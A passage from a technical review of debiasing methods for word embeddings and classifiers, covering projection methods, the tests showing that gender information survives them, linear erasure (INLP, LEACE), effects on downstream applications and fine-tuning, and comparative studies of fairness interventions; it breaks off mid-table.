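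GN-GloVe lowered the average projection of occupation words from 0.080 to 0.052. Hard-Debiased, applied to the same kind of vectors, lowered it to 0.019. Even when bias is defined as this projection, GN-GloVe removed only about a third of it, so the traces of bias that later tests found are less surprising in GN-GloVe than in Hard-Debiased.

### What could still be recovered

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested both embeddings for gender information outside the gender direction. They labelled words male-biased or female-biased by their projection onto that direction in an uncorrected embedding, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then measured how much of this labelling they could reconstruct from the corrected vectors.

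They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and used a standard algorithm to divide the 1,000 vectors into two clusters, without giving it the male and female labels. If debiasing had removed all gender information from the vectors, the clusters would match the labels for about 50% of the words. For the Hard-Debiased embedding, the clusters matched the labels for 92.5% of the words.

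Gonen and Goldberg got a similar result with a classifier. They trained it on the labels of 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and had it predict the labels of the other 4,000. It got about 70 words wrong with the original word2vec vectors and about 445 wrong with the Hard-Debiased vectors. The correction had removed some information, but the classifier was still right almost nine times in ten.

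After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The share of a word's nearest neighbours that were originally male-biased remained strongly correlated with the word's own original bias. The correlation also held for professions, which are neutral by definition.

| Test | word2vec | Hard-Debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
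| Clusters matching the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The last experiment used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words are to two other sets. Gonen and Goldberg tested whether male first names were closer than female ones to words about careers, mathematics and science, as opposed to family and the arts. They used names because both methods already handled words such as "girl" and "brother" well. All three associations remained statistically significant in both embeddings, though the science association in Hard-Debiased was only just significant (p = 0.047, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

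From these results they concluded that the two methods mostly hide gender bias.

### Why the words stay where they were

Removing the gender direction changes very little about how similar neutral words are to each other. The similarity of two words is a sum over all directions, and the gender direction contributes the product of their projections onto it. For two occupations with the average projection of 0.08, that product is about 0.006, on a scale from −1 to 1. Even two words with projections of 0.3 would lose only 0.09. Neutral words therefore keep much the same neighbours, and words that were grouped by stereotype remain grouped.

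Removing more directions does not solve this. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) computed the main directions in which gendered word pairs differ and deleted them one by one from three embeddings. The first direction accounted for about 48% of the variation among the pairs, and deleting it brought direct bias close to zero in all three embeddings. With further deletions, scores on the association test changed slowly and irregularly, while the vectors moved steadily further from their original positions and lost more of their neighbours.

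In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) defended the principle of projection by proving that, under certain conditions, projection gives the same vectors as training on a text in which the two words of each chosen pair are interchangeable. The guarantee covers only those pairs, so an embedding corrected for "man" and "woman" may still associate a word more closely with "policeman" than with "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that this is why gender clusters survive. Hard-Debiased as published also doesn't meet their conditions, because it scales all vectors to the same length and removes a single combined direction, while the proof requires removing every direction the pairs span.

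Even making "he" and "she" interchangeable would not break the link between "handsome" and "engineer". If a text describes men as handsome engineers, swapping half its pronouns would not change how often the two words appear side by side.

### How much the 2019 tests prove

Some of the information that survived is ordinary word meaning. The most female-biased words in the Hard-Debiased test included "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding". The male-biased ones included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", with "teammates" and "knee surgery" lower on the list. Many of the male-biased words come from sports reporting, and an embedding should place them near each other whatever the sex of the players. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to preserve such associations within stereotyped subjects like fashion and football, and pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" are both male-biased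 but similar for good reason.

Chance would therefore produce a score of 50% on the clustering test, but it is unclear whether a fair embedding should score the same. George and colleagues criticised the tests because a word's stereotype can partly be predicted from its legitimate meaning, so nobody knows how scattered the words ought to be. The objection is weaker for the results on professions. It is reasonable for a fair embedding to keep "nurse" near "caregiver", but the number of male-biased neighbours correlated with the original bias across a whole list of jobs. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also aimed to reduce gender associations among neutral words and had offered the softball example as a sign of progress, but the 2019 tests show that this progress was limited.

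Another difficulty is that the labels came from the original projection, so the tests measure how well someone can reconstruct the old measure of bias, which agreed only moderately with human judgements. The clustering test also used only words at the extremes of that projection, about 4% of the vocabulary for Hard-Debiased, and words near the middle might be much harder to sort.

*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, addressed part of this problem by choosing the most biased words with 23 gendered pairs from a separate analogy test. The direction used to label the words was therefore no longer the one the method removed. Projection still failed to break up the clusters. The finding does not depend on using the same pairs for the correction and the test, though the labels still came from an uncorrected embedding.

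Gonen and Goldberg argued that an application could exploit the gender associations that remained after debiasing, though they did not test one. For example, a program that screens résumés might learn from past decisions to prefer one stereotypically male term and then extend the preference to terms with similar embeddings. Their classifier shows that this kind of generalisation is possible, but they trained it to find gender. A résumé program would learn to do so only if gender helped it reproduce past decisions. Zhao and colleagues had already tested debiased embeddings in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap between its scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 30.2 points with ordinary GloVe, 20.5 with GN-GloVe, and 16.1 with GN-GloVe after they deleted the gender coordinate.

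The experiments thus support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Both embeddings still contain gender information, so a developer should not treat either as neutral just because its projections are small. The tests cannot determine how much of the remaining information is unfair or how much harm it does.

### When the measure becomes the target

Hard-Debiased removes projections, and its success was measured partly by projections. A method can score well on the quantity it was built to reduce, so a better test uses a measure its designers did not target. Bommasani and Liang (2022) ran such a test in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*. For each concept, they calculated the average similarity between its words and the words for each social group, converted these similarities into shares, and measured how far the shares were from an equal split.

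They compared the measure with US employment figures for 104 professions to show that it captured something real. Across the decades of the twentieth century, its correlation with the gender imbalance in those jobs was 0.83, compared with 0.26 for the measure of Bolukbasi and colleagues. With recent figures the correlations were 0.42 and 0.05, though two older measures based on average similarity did better than both. Agreement with employment figures shows that a measure detects real segregation in the labour market, but not that it measures unfairness.

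They then re-measured eight published corrections. Six were versions of a method by Manzini and colleagues (2019), who had extended projection to race and religion.

| Correction | Attribute | Targeted measure | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-Debiased | gender | 0.050 → 0.041 | 0.011 → 0.004 |
| GN-GloVe | gender | 0.191 → 0.083 | 0.009 → 0.016 |
| Manzini, soft | gender | 0.330 → 0.197 | 0.008 → 0.012 |
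| Manzini, hard | gender | 0.330 → 0.281 | 0.008 → 0.024 |
| Manzini, soft | race | 0.026 → −0.055 | 0.018 → 0.018 |
| Manzini, hard | race | 0.026 → 0.005 | 0.018 → 0.023 |
| Manzini, soft | religion | 0.253 → 0.126 | 0.023 → 0.024 |
| Manzini, hard | religion | 0.253 → 0.217 | 0.023 → 0.074 |

Every debiasing method reduced bias on the measure it targeted. Bommasani and Liang reported that seven of the eight methods increased bias on their own measure, and connected this with the economists' rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The printed figures show a slightly weaker pattern, since bias was unchanged to three decimal places for one of the seven and rose by only 0.001 for another. Only Hard-Debiased, the method that had drawn most of the criticism, clearly reduced bias on their measure.

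The count of seven is also weaker evidence about debiasing in general than it seems. Bommasani and Liang traced the poor results of the Manzini corrections to the measure they targeted. For the word "scientist", this measure adds the similarity to "man" and the similarity to "woman", although bias lies in the difference between them. A correction can lower the sum by moving "scientist" away from both words while leaving the imbalance unchanged or making it worse. Six of the eight results therefore show what happens when developers optimise a faulty formula.

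The association test can mislead too. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that it can show bias in a neutral word merely because the male and female comparison words differ in frequency. An experimenter who uses very short word lists can get almost any answer. They found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when they used "masculine" and "feminine" as the comparison words, but more female when they used "man" and "woman". The 2019 experiments are less open to this problem because they used longer lists.

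Hall Maudslay and colleagues found a case where the two kinds of test gave conflicting results. They gave a version of Hard-Debiased 5,000 paired first names to equalise, in addition to its usual pairs. On embeddings trained on Wikipedia, it then did better than every other method on the association tests. The link between names and careers fell from 1.88 to 0.85, on a scale where 2 is the maximum, but the clusters of stereotyped words remained. The names and careers test uses first names to represent gender, so the method had directly altered the words being tested.

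### Methods built to answer the criticism

Their solution changed the text before training. An earlier technique copies the text and swaps gendered words in the copy, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appears as "the man cleaned the kitchen". A more careful version leaves a pronoun alone when it refers to a named person, to avoid nonsense such as "Elizabeth ... he". But if the text describes Tom as a powerful executive, the copy then repeats that description and strengthens the association between men and power.

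Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swapped names. They paired 2,500 male first names with 2,500 female ones that were about as common and as strongly associated with one gender, and applied the swaps to a random half of the documents so that no text appeared twice. Clusters of the most biased words became 49% less pure on average, and only the methods that swapped names in the text achieved this. They called it a partial solution. On Wikipedia text, all three stereotypes in the association test remained statistically significant.

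In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) kept the projection method but suspected that word frequency was interfering with it. When they doubled the sentences containing "boy" and retrained the embedding, the length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". If frequency distorts the gender direction, removing a frequency-related direction before the projection should improve debiasing.

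To find that direction, their algorithm tries the main directions in the embedding one at a time. It removes a candidate, applies Hard-Debiased, runs the clustering test from 2019, and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest score. The results for 500 male-biased and 500 female-biased words were:

| Embedding | Original | Hard-Debiased | Double-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
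| word2vec | 99.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |

Double-Hard selects the direction to remove by minimising the clustering score, so a score near 50% is weak evidence that the bias is gone. On the association test, which it did not optimise, it was barely better than Hard-Debiased. With GloVe, the link between names and careers had a strength of 1.81 originally, 1.55 after Hard-Debiased and 1.53 after Double-Hard. Double-Hard did narrow the gap in a pronoun-resolution program more than Hard-Debiased did, which suggests that the improvement was not confined to the clustering score.

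The table also shows that the 2019 tests give unstable results. For Hard-Debiased on word2vec, Gonen and Goldberg had measured 92.5%, while Wang and colleagues measured 74.3%. They skipped scaling every vector to the same length, which may explain part of the difference. This 18-point gap is nearly as large as Double-Hard's further improvement.

Other researchers also adopted the 2019 experiments as a standard. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (2021) scores methods on clustering, neighbour correlation, professions and classification. Of the methods compared in *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020), only the paper's own prevented a classifier from recovering the gender of stereotyped words, though the debiasing methods differed much less from one another than from the original embedding.

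Gonen and Goldberg had expected adversarial debiasing, in which a second model tries to detect gender during training, to be equally superficial, but they did not test it. Kenna (2021) tested it in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*. Clusters matched the labels for 66% of words, compared with 88.9% after projection, and the neighbour correlation was 0.43 rather than 0.69. The embedding covered only 1,312 words, all from the text of *Metamorphosis*, so the experiment gives a reason to test the method at full scale but shows little else.

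A method that removes too much can damage legitimate meaning. *OSCaR* (2020) points out that projection weakens the association of "pregnant" with "female" and "mother". In one example, a program used a valid gender association to judge whether one sentence followed from another. After debiasing, it gave the correct answer a probability of only 16%.

George and colleagues tried to be more selective by correcting the counts of which words occur together before training. Suppose two-thirds of the engineers in a text are men, and the text is three times as likely to call a male engineer handsome as a female one. If half the engineers were women, "handsome" would appear with "engineer" 6/7 as often, so the method reduces the count by about a seventh. The correction reduced the link between stereotyped adjectives and stereotyped professions from 1.14 to 0.81. Swapping gendered words reduced it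 only to 1.03, and reversed the direct stereotypes about mathematics and science. But the count correction barely reduced the association between names and careers, from 1.77 to 1.71.

Professions avoid the problem with words like "breastfeeding" because their definitions don't tie them to one sex. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the clustering test on the most stereotyped professions. Most earlier methods did no better than the original embeddings, while the paper's own gender-neutral method lowered the score to about 60%. Like the name-swapping experiments, the paper identifies first names as a main source of the gender information that other methods fail to remove.

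## Stronger removal methods and their effect on applications

Gonen and Goldberg found that two debiased word embeddings still contained gender information, and argued that an application could exploit it. Their finding leaves open whether any method can remove an attribute completely, and whether removing it makes an application's decisions fairer.

### Information that survives adversarial training

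In adversarial debiasing, a model called the adversary tries to guess the protected attribute. If it does no better than chance, a developer may conclude that the attribute is gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether that conclusion is justified in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*.

Elazar and Goldberg trained a neural network to turn a tweet into a vector and to predict from the vector whether the tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji. The protected attribute was the author's race, which an earlier program had estimated from location and wording. Each racial group wrote equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, so knowing an author's race did not help predict the emoji. Even so, when they trained the network without an adversary, a separate classifier could predict race from the vectors with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

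The results looked much better with an adversary, whose accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier on the finished vectors, using the same design and data as the adversary. The new classifier was 56.0% accurate, and 59.7% accurate on tweets not used in the adversarial training. In a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, new classifiers recovered race, gender and age with 57.3% to 63.1% accuracy.

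Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. Using five adversaries at once lowered the recovery of race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. No setting worked best in every case, and none eliminated the leakage. New classifiers also succeeded on the tweets used for the adversarial training, so memorisation did not cause the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg suspected that the cause was rare words, which may occur too seldom for the adversary to affect them much.

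A prediction that is 56% accurate is weak evidence about any one author. The leak was larger when race and emoji were correlated in the data, as race and past decisions often are in hiring or lending records. With the correlated data, a new classifier predicted race with 73.5% accuracy when the model was trained without an adversary and 60.6% when it was trained with one. Five adversaries reduced this to 58.6%, but accuracy on the main task fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

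### Removing an attribute one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the adversary with a series of projections. Gonen and Goldberg were both among the authors. The method, iterative nullspace projection, works against linear classifiers, which multiply each coordinate of a vector by a weight, add the results and compare the total with a cutoff. It has three steps:

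1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute.
2. Subtract from every vector the part that this classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until a new classifier can do no better than guessing.

Suppose the first classifier has the weights (3, 4). It gives the vector (2, 1) a score of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The second step divides this score by 3² + 4² = 25 to get 0.4, then subtracts 0.4 times the weights from the vector, which leaves (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The vectors that a classifier scores at 0 form its nullspace. The same step moves every other vector into the nullspace, so the classifier can no longer tell people apart. But other combinations of an embedding's hundreds of coordinates may still reveal the attribute, so the process has to continue.

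Hard-Debiased removes a direction that people chose in advance, while this method learns its directions from the data. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions defined by pairs such as "woman" and "man", a linear classifier's accuracy at sorting words by their original gender bias fell from 100% to 80.7%. Removing ten learned directions instead lowered it to 54.4%, and removing 35 lowered it to 49.3%.

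They also repeated the 2019 tests. The clusters of male-biased and female-biased words disappeared, and first names no longer had a significant association with careers, mathematics or science. But a profession's original bias still correlated with the bias of its neighbours, at 0.734 compared with 0.852 before. A small neural network recovered the original bias labels with 85.0% accuracy. Another non-linear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used in 2019, did no better than chance, so a developer who tried only that classifier would have missed the remaining bias.

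Ravfogel and colleagues then tested their method on classifiers that predict a person's profession, from a list of 28, using 393,423 short biographies from the web. For each profession they compared the true positive rates of men and women, and they combined the 28 gaps into one average. With vectors from BERT, a widely used language model, debiasing reduced the average gap from 0.184 to 0.095 and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. With simple word counts, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose slightly.

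Removing the attribute reduced performance more when it was closely linked to the outcome. In an experiment with tweets, this link was varied by changing the share of positive tweets written in African-American English and giving negative tweets the opposite mix.

| Share of positive tweets in African-American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | True positive gap before | True positive gap after |
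|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Some of the lost accuracy was probably no real loss, since removing dialect took away a shortcut. The original classifier did better as the imbalance grew, presumably because it could use dialect as a clue to mood. But at 80% the corrected classifier was 8 points less accurate than the one trained on balanced data, so the projections must have removed useful information as well.

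### What a linear guarantee covers

Each round of nullspace projection deletes a direction that may also carry something useful, and the BERT experiment used 300 classifiers. That many rounds may be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection, based on the difference between the groups' average vectors, gave protection comparable to that of 35 rounds and changed words' neighbours less.

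Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved a theorem that explains why one step can be enough. No linear predictor can use an attribute if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. When the averages match, a linear predictor's average output is the same for every group, because its average output for a group equals its output for that group's average vector. The usual training penalties are convex, so spreading a group's predictions around their average never lowers the expected penalty. A linear predictor therefore cannot do better than giving everyone the same answer.

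Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

1. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, which is known as whitening.
2. It removes the directions along which the groups' averages differ.
3. It reverses the rescaling.

LEACE removes a single direction for an attribute with two groups. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase part of speech, an attribute with 18 categories, from BERT's vectors, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing.

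The guarantee that no linear classifier can recover gender is narrower than it sounds. Suppose each vector has one coordinate, with half the men at −1, half at +1, and all the women at 0. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds, and a logistic regression would give everyone the same probability of being a man. But the square of the coordinate is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, so a classifier that can compute squares can identify everyone correctly. Even a linear score works in part if someone picks the cutoff by hand. With equal numbers of men and women, classifying only those above 0.5 as men is correct 75% of the time. The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the method, and estimation error can leave a weak linear signal in new data.

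Non-linear removal is much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that blocking every non-linear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the attribute could be present in a form as hard to decode as an encrypted message. Earlier researchers tried kernel methods, which handle some curved boundaries, but protection fitted to one kernel did not transfer well to others. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that uses a neural classifier. It calculates how the classifier's prediction changes around each vector, then moves the vector to where the classifier can no longer distinguish the groups. This goes beyond linear protection, but it does not guarantee that a different classifier will fail.

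### Why complete removal can conflict with fair treatment

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a perfect eraser would leave behind some information about an attribute whenever the attribute and the task are statistically linked and the representation remains useful for the task.

Consider a dataset of nurses and surgeons in which 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A score that depended only on profession, with 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, would average 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Erasing gender from the whole population requires equal averages. If the score must still separate nurses from surgeons by one point within each sex, the only way to equalise the averages is to place women 0.6 lower than men in the same profession:

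| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Surgeons | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The score no longer differs by gender on average, but among nurses it is considerably lower for women than for men, the kind of difference that true positive rates measure. This is a version of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. He and colleagues proved that it arises under both linear erasure and complete statistical independence, so a stronger method cannot avoid it.

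An attribute can also remain recoverable when it is unrelated to the task. If a representation records only whether two independent coin tosses match, nobody can infer either result from the representation alone, but anyone who also knows the first result can work out the second.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After erasure, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor could nevertheless have concluded that the erasure had succeeded, because an attack on the whole population predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone would have. Tests on 85 pairs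 of attributes in photographs of faces gave a similar result for all four models studied, and the whole-population check was less accurate when the two attributes were more strongly linked.

They proposed removing group differences separately within each task category and letting the overall averages differ. On the X-rays, this restored most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and it leaked about as much group information as LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea for the biographies, training each gender classifier on members of one randomly chosen profession. With both methods, the representation still reveals group membership to the extent that diagnosis or profession does.

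The X-ray study was about privacy, where any leak may matter, but fairness depends more on how an application uses the information.

### Debiased embeddings inside applications

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, found that the standard correction for gender bias in embeddings could make a text classifier more biased. Bolukbasi and colleagues had been too optimistic in 2016 when they wrote that applications could use their debiased embeddings without amplifying gender bias.

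The cause is the words that the correction leaves unchanged, such as "he", "she" and "Mr". Many words originally carry a little gender information mixed with other meaning, but after the correction a few words carry it in a pure form that a classifier can easily use. Prost and colleagues therefore also studied a stronger variant that removes the gender direction from every word. Words that differ only in gender then receive identical vectors, so a classifier can no longer distinguish "he" from "she". This would be unacceptable in a translation program, but a program that predicts someone's profession may not need the distinction.

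Intrinsic measures assess bias inside a representation, while extrinsic measures assess it in an application's decisions. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested hundreds of trained models and casts doubt on the assumption that reducing intrinsic bias also reduces bias in applications. Researchers who debias embeddings usually make this assumption and report intrinsic measures.

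The researchers made some embeddings less stereotyped and others more so, to get a wide range of bias. One technique removed stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, and the other moved chosen words closer together or further apart after training. They avoided simple projection because the 2019 tests had shown that it leaves words' neighbours in place. They computed the Word Embedding Association Test for each embedding, then built an application on that embedding and measured the gap in performance between groups. One application resolved pronouns, and the other detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

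No relationship held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. The clearest relationship was in pronoun resolution with word2vec, where the two kinds of measure had a moderate positive correlation. They had none with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word. In English hate speech detection, measured bias in the embeddings correlated with the gap in how much hate speech the program found, but the correlation was positive when the embeddings were altered one way and negative when they were altered the other. Results also differed between the unaltered embeddings. The program's hate speech labels were correct more often for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women with fastText, by 10 points, but less often with word2vec, by 4 points.

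### Matching the two measures

Katô and Miyao (2024) pointed out in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the two measures had often concerned different stereotypes. An association test might measure whether men are closer to mathematics and women to the arts, while the pronoun test checks whether a program more readily links "he" to doctors and "she" to secretaries. An embedding could improve on the first test and stay the same on the second.

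They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings per setting and took the words for the association test from the application's own test data. For pronoun resolution, these were the stereotyped occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". The correlation between the association test and the program's bias was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original word lists.

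Mismatched tests therefore explain part of the missing correlation. But matching them did not help with hate speech, where correlations remained between −0.23 and 0.33 for gender and race. Katô and Miyao suggested that the two tasks are different in kind. A pronoun program has to connect "she" with "secretary" or "physician", which is very close to what the association test measures. A hate speech program's decision depends on much more than the distance between two words, because a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hateful.

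Even with a strong correlation, an application can be unfair when its embedding has a bias score of zero. When the association test found no bias in an embedding, the pronoun program still scored about 10 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. The program also learns from its own training examples, which can contain stereotypes.

### Whether a correction survives fine-tuning

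Most newer language applications start from a general language model instead of a fixed embedding. Developers fine-tune the model by continuing its training on examples of their own task. Unlike training an application on frozen vectors, fine-tuning can change the representation itself and undo an earlier correction.

In *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022), Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki applied three debiasing methods to seven models related to BERT. The first trained the model further on text with gendered words swapped, the second increased dropout (the random disabling of parts of a network during training), and the third trained gender associations out of the model's internal vectors. All three reduced bias on intrinsic measures, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

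The results changed after fine-tuning. On a sentence-similarity test, which checks whether a model rates "a nurse is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", the corrected models tended to be less biased than the originals, but they tended to be more biased when predicting professions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Kaneko and colleagues also measured bias in two of the models every 500 training steps and found that it rose during fine-tuning in both the original and the corrected versions.

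They traced this to the task data. In the sentence-inference examples, masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by 139,575 to 55,588. Labels can add bias even when the sentences have none, for instance if annotators mark "a nurse is walking" as implying that a woman is walking. The similarity data had the smallest imbalance, which fits the better result there, but there were also far fewer similarity examples, so the models had less time to relearn any bias.

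Jin and colleagues had been more hopeful in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021), arguing that the benefit of an earlier correction can carry over to a fine-tuned model. Kaneko and colleagues objected that the Jin study's evaluation covered only one model and two datasets, both about gender stereotypes. The objection limits how far the finding generalises but does not refute it. Together, the two studies suggest that transfer is possible but that a developer cannot assume it for a new task.

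### When leftover information does harm

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) separated the information a model contains from the information it uses. They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to predict professions from biographies, some on the original data and others on corrected data. They then froze everything except the final layer, which turns the internal vector into a decision, and retrained that layer on the original data.

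They measured bias as the correlation, across professions, between the gap in true positive rates and the share of women. To measure the gender information left in the vectors, they trained another classifier to predict gender from them and calculated how much the vectors compress a description of the gender labels. Higher compression means gender is easier to extract.

| Training data | Compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
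|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples until each profession had equal numbers of men and women more than halved the correlation. Retraining the final layer on unbalanced data reversed nearly all of that improvement, because the vectors still contained gender information that the new layer could use and did. Removing names and gendered words took out far more of this information but barely reduced the correlation. Retraining then brought back almost no bias because little had been removed.

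Pronoun resolution is a better example of a lasting correction. Orgad and colleagues added copies of the training examples with the genders swapped, which reduced the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. The gap rose to 3.7 after retraining. When they also replaced names with neutral markers, the gap was 2.4 before retraining and 2.9 after.

In another experiment, they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a final layer on the balanced biographies. The correlation was 0.15, lower than in any fine-tuned version, even though the model's gender information had not been removed. A representation full of gender information can therefore support fairly even-handed decisions, as long as the final layer is trained on data in which gender has little predictive value.

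Retraining also undid much of the benefit of linear erasure. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the biographies, the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier to the corrected vectors raised its accuracy slightly, from 77.3% to 78.1%, but widened the gap to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement. This happened even though no linear classifier could extract gender from the corrected vectors across the whole population. A likely explanation, based on the theorem of He and colleagues, is that erasure across the whole population can leave gender differences within a profession, which a refitted classifier can use.

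Hidden bias is thus mainly a risk for later use. For professions, the compression score explained only about 5% of the variation in the correlation measure before retraining, but 30% afterwards. Leftover information was therefore a better guide to how a model would treat men and women after retraining than to how it treated them at the time.

A company that never changes its classifier can judge it by its decisions, even if its internal vectors still contain information about gender. That information becomes dangerous when the company retrains the classifier on past decisions in which gender predicts the outcome, or when a developer publishes the vectors for others to build on. In those cases, correcting the vectors gives some protection, but only a new test of the retrained application can establish how much.

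## Comparisons of debiasing methods for classifiers

Developers can choose from many debiasing methods, but the papers that introduce them rarely show how the methods compare. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that 90% of fairness papers use no more than three datasets. Researchers also prepare their data differently, so published results may not be comparable even on the same dataset. Several teams have therefore tested many methods side by side.

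### Results that change with the split

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues compared four fairness methods with ordinary classifiers. They used five datasets: US census incomes, German credit records, the results of a promotion exam for firefighters, and two versions of the COMPAS data. They made ten random splits of each dataset, with two-thirds for training and one-third for testing, and used the same splits for every method.

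No method was both the fairest and the most accurate on all the datasets. Many fairness measures rose and fell together, so a method that aimed at one often did well on others. But the fairness of a single method could vary widely from one train-test split to the next. On the census data, one method offered perhaps the best balance between accuracy and equal treatment of men and women, but Friedler and colleagues thought its variability might make it a less desirable choice. A developer who tests such a method on only one split may report a result that is due to chance.

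Small samples explain part of this. The firefighter data cover 118 people, so each test set held about 39, and a few changed decisions could shift a group's rate considerably. Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) inspected the code and proposed another cause in *FairPrep*. Friedler and colleagues had tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings that control things such as how complex a model can become, for the fairness methods. They had left the ordinary classifiers at their defaults, including those that some fairness methods build on. They had also chosen the fairness settings by their scores on the test data, which a developer would not have in practice.

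Schelter and colleagues then ran 1,344 experiments on 1,000 German credit records, using tuned and untuned models and several fairness corrections. In many cases, tuning made the model more accurate and its fairness less variable. They concluded that the earlier instability might come from untuned models. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one small dataset and they could not reproduce the original results directly. They also found that on the firefighter data, logistic regression was often less than 50% accurate when the numerical features were not on a common scale, a failure that a careless researcher could blame on the fairness method.

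Later evidence on stability is mixed. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) tested 18 variants of fairness methods on three datasets and reported that most gave stable results when the training data changed. Agrawal and colleagues, who used ten times as many splits as Friedler's team, found that results varied widely.

### Balanced data and image classifiers

A correction can also fail for reasons unrelated to chance. Balancing the training data is an intuitive remedy, and *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested it on two collections of photographs of people: COCO, which labels objects, and imSitu, which labels activities. In imSitu, women appear cooking twice as often as men, and earlier models trained on it had predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

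To measure this amplification, Wang and colleagues trained a second classifier to guess a person's gender from an image's correct labels alone. On COCO it was right 67.7% of the time, because some objects appear more often with one gender. They then had a classifier guess gender from the image model's outputs. Since the model makes mistakes, they compared this result with guesses from correct labels that they had randomly altered until they were as inaccurate as the model's outputs. The amplification is how much more accurately gender can be guessed from the model's outputs than from the altered labels.

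| Gender guessed correctly from | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
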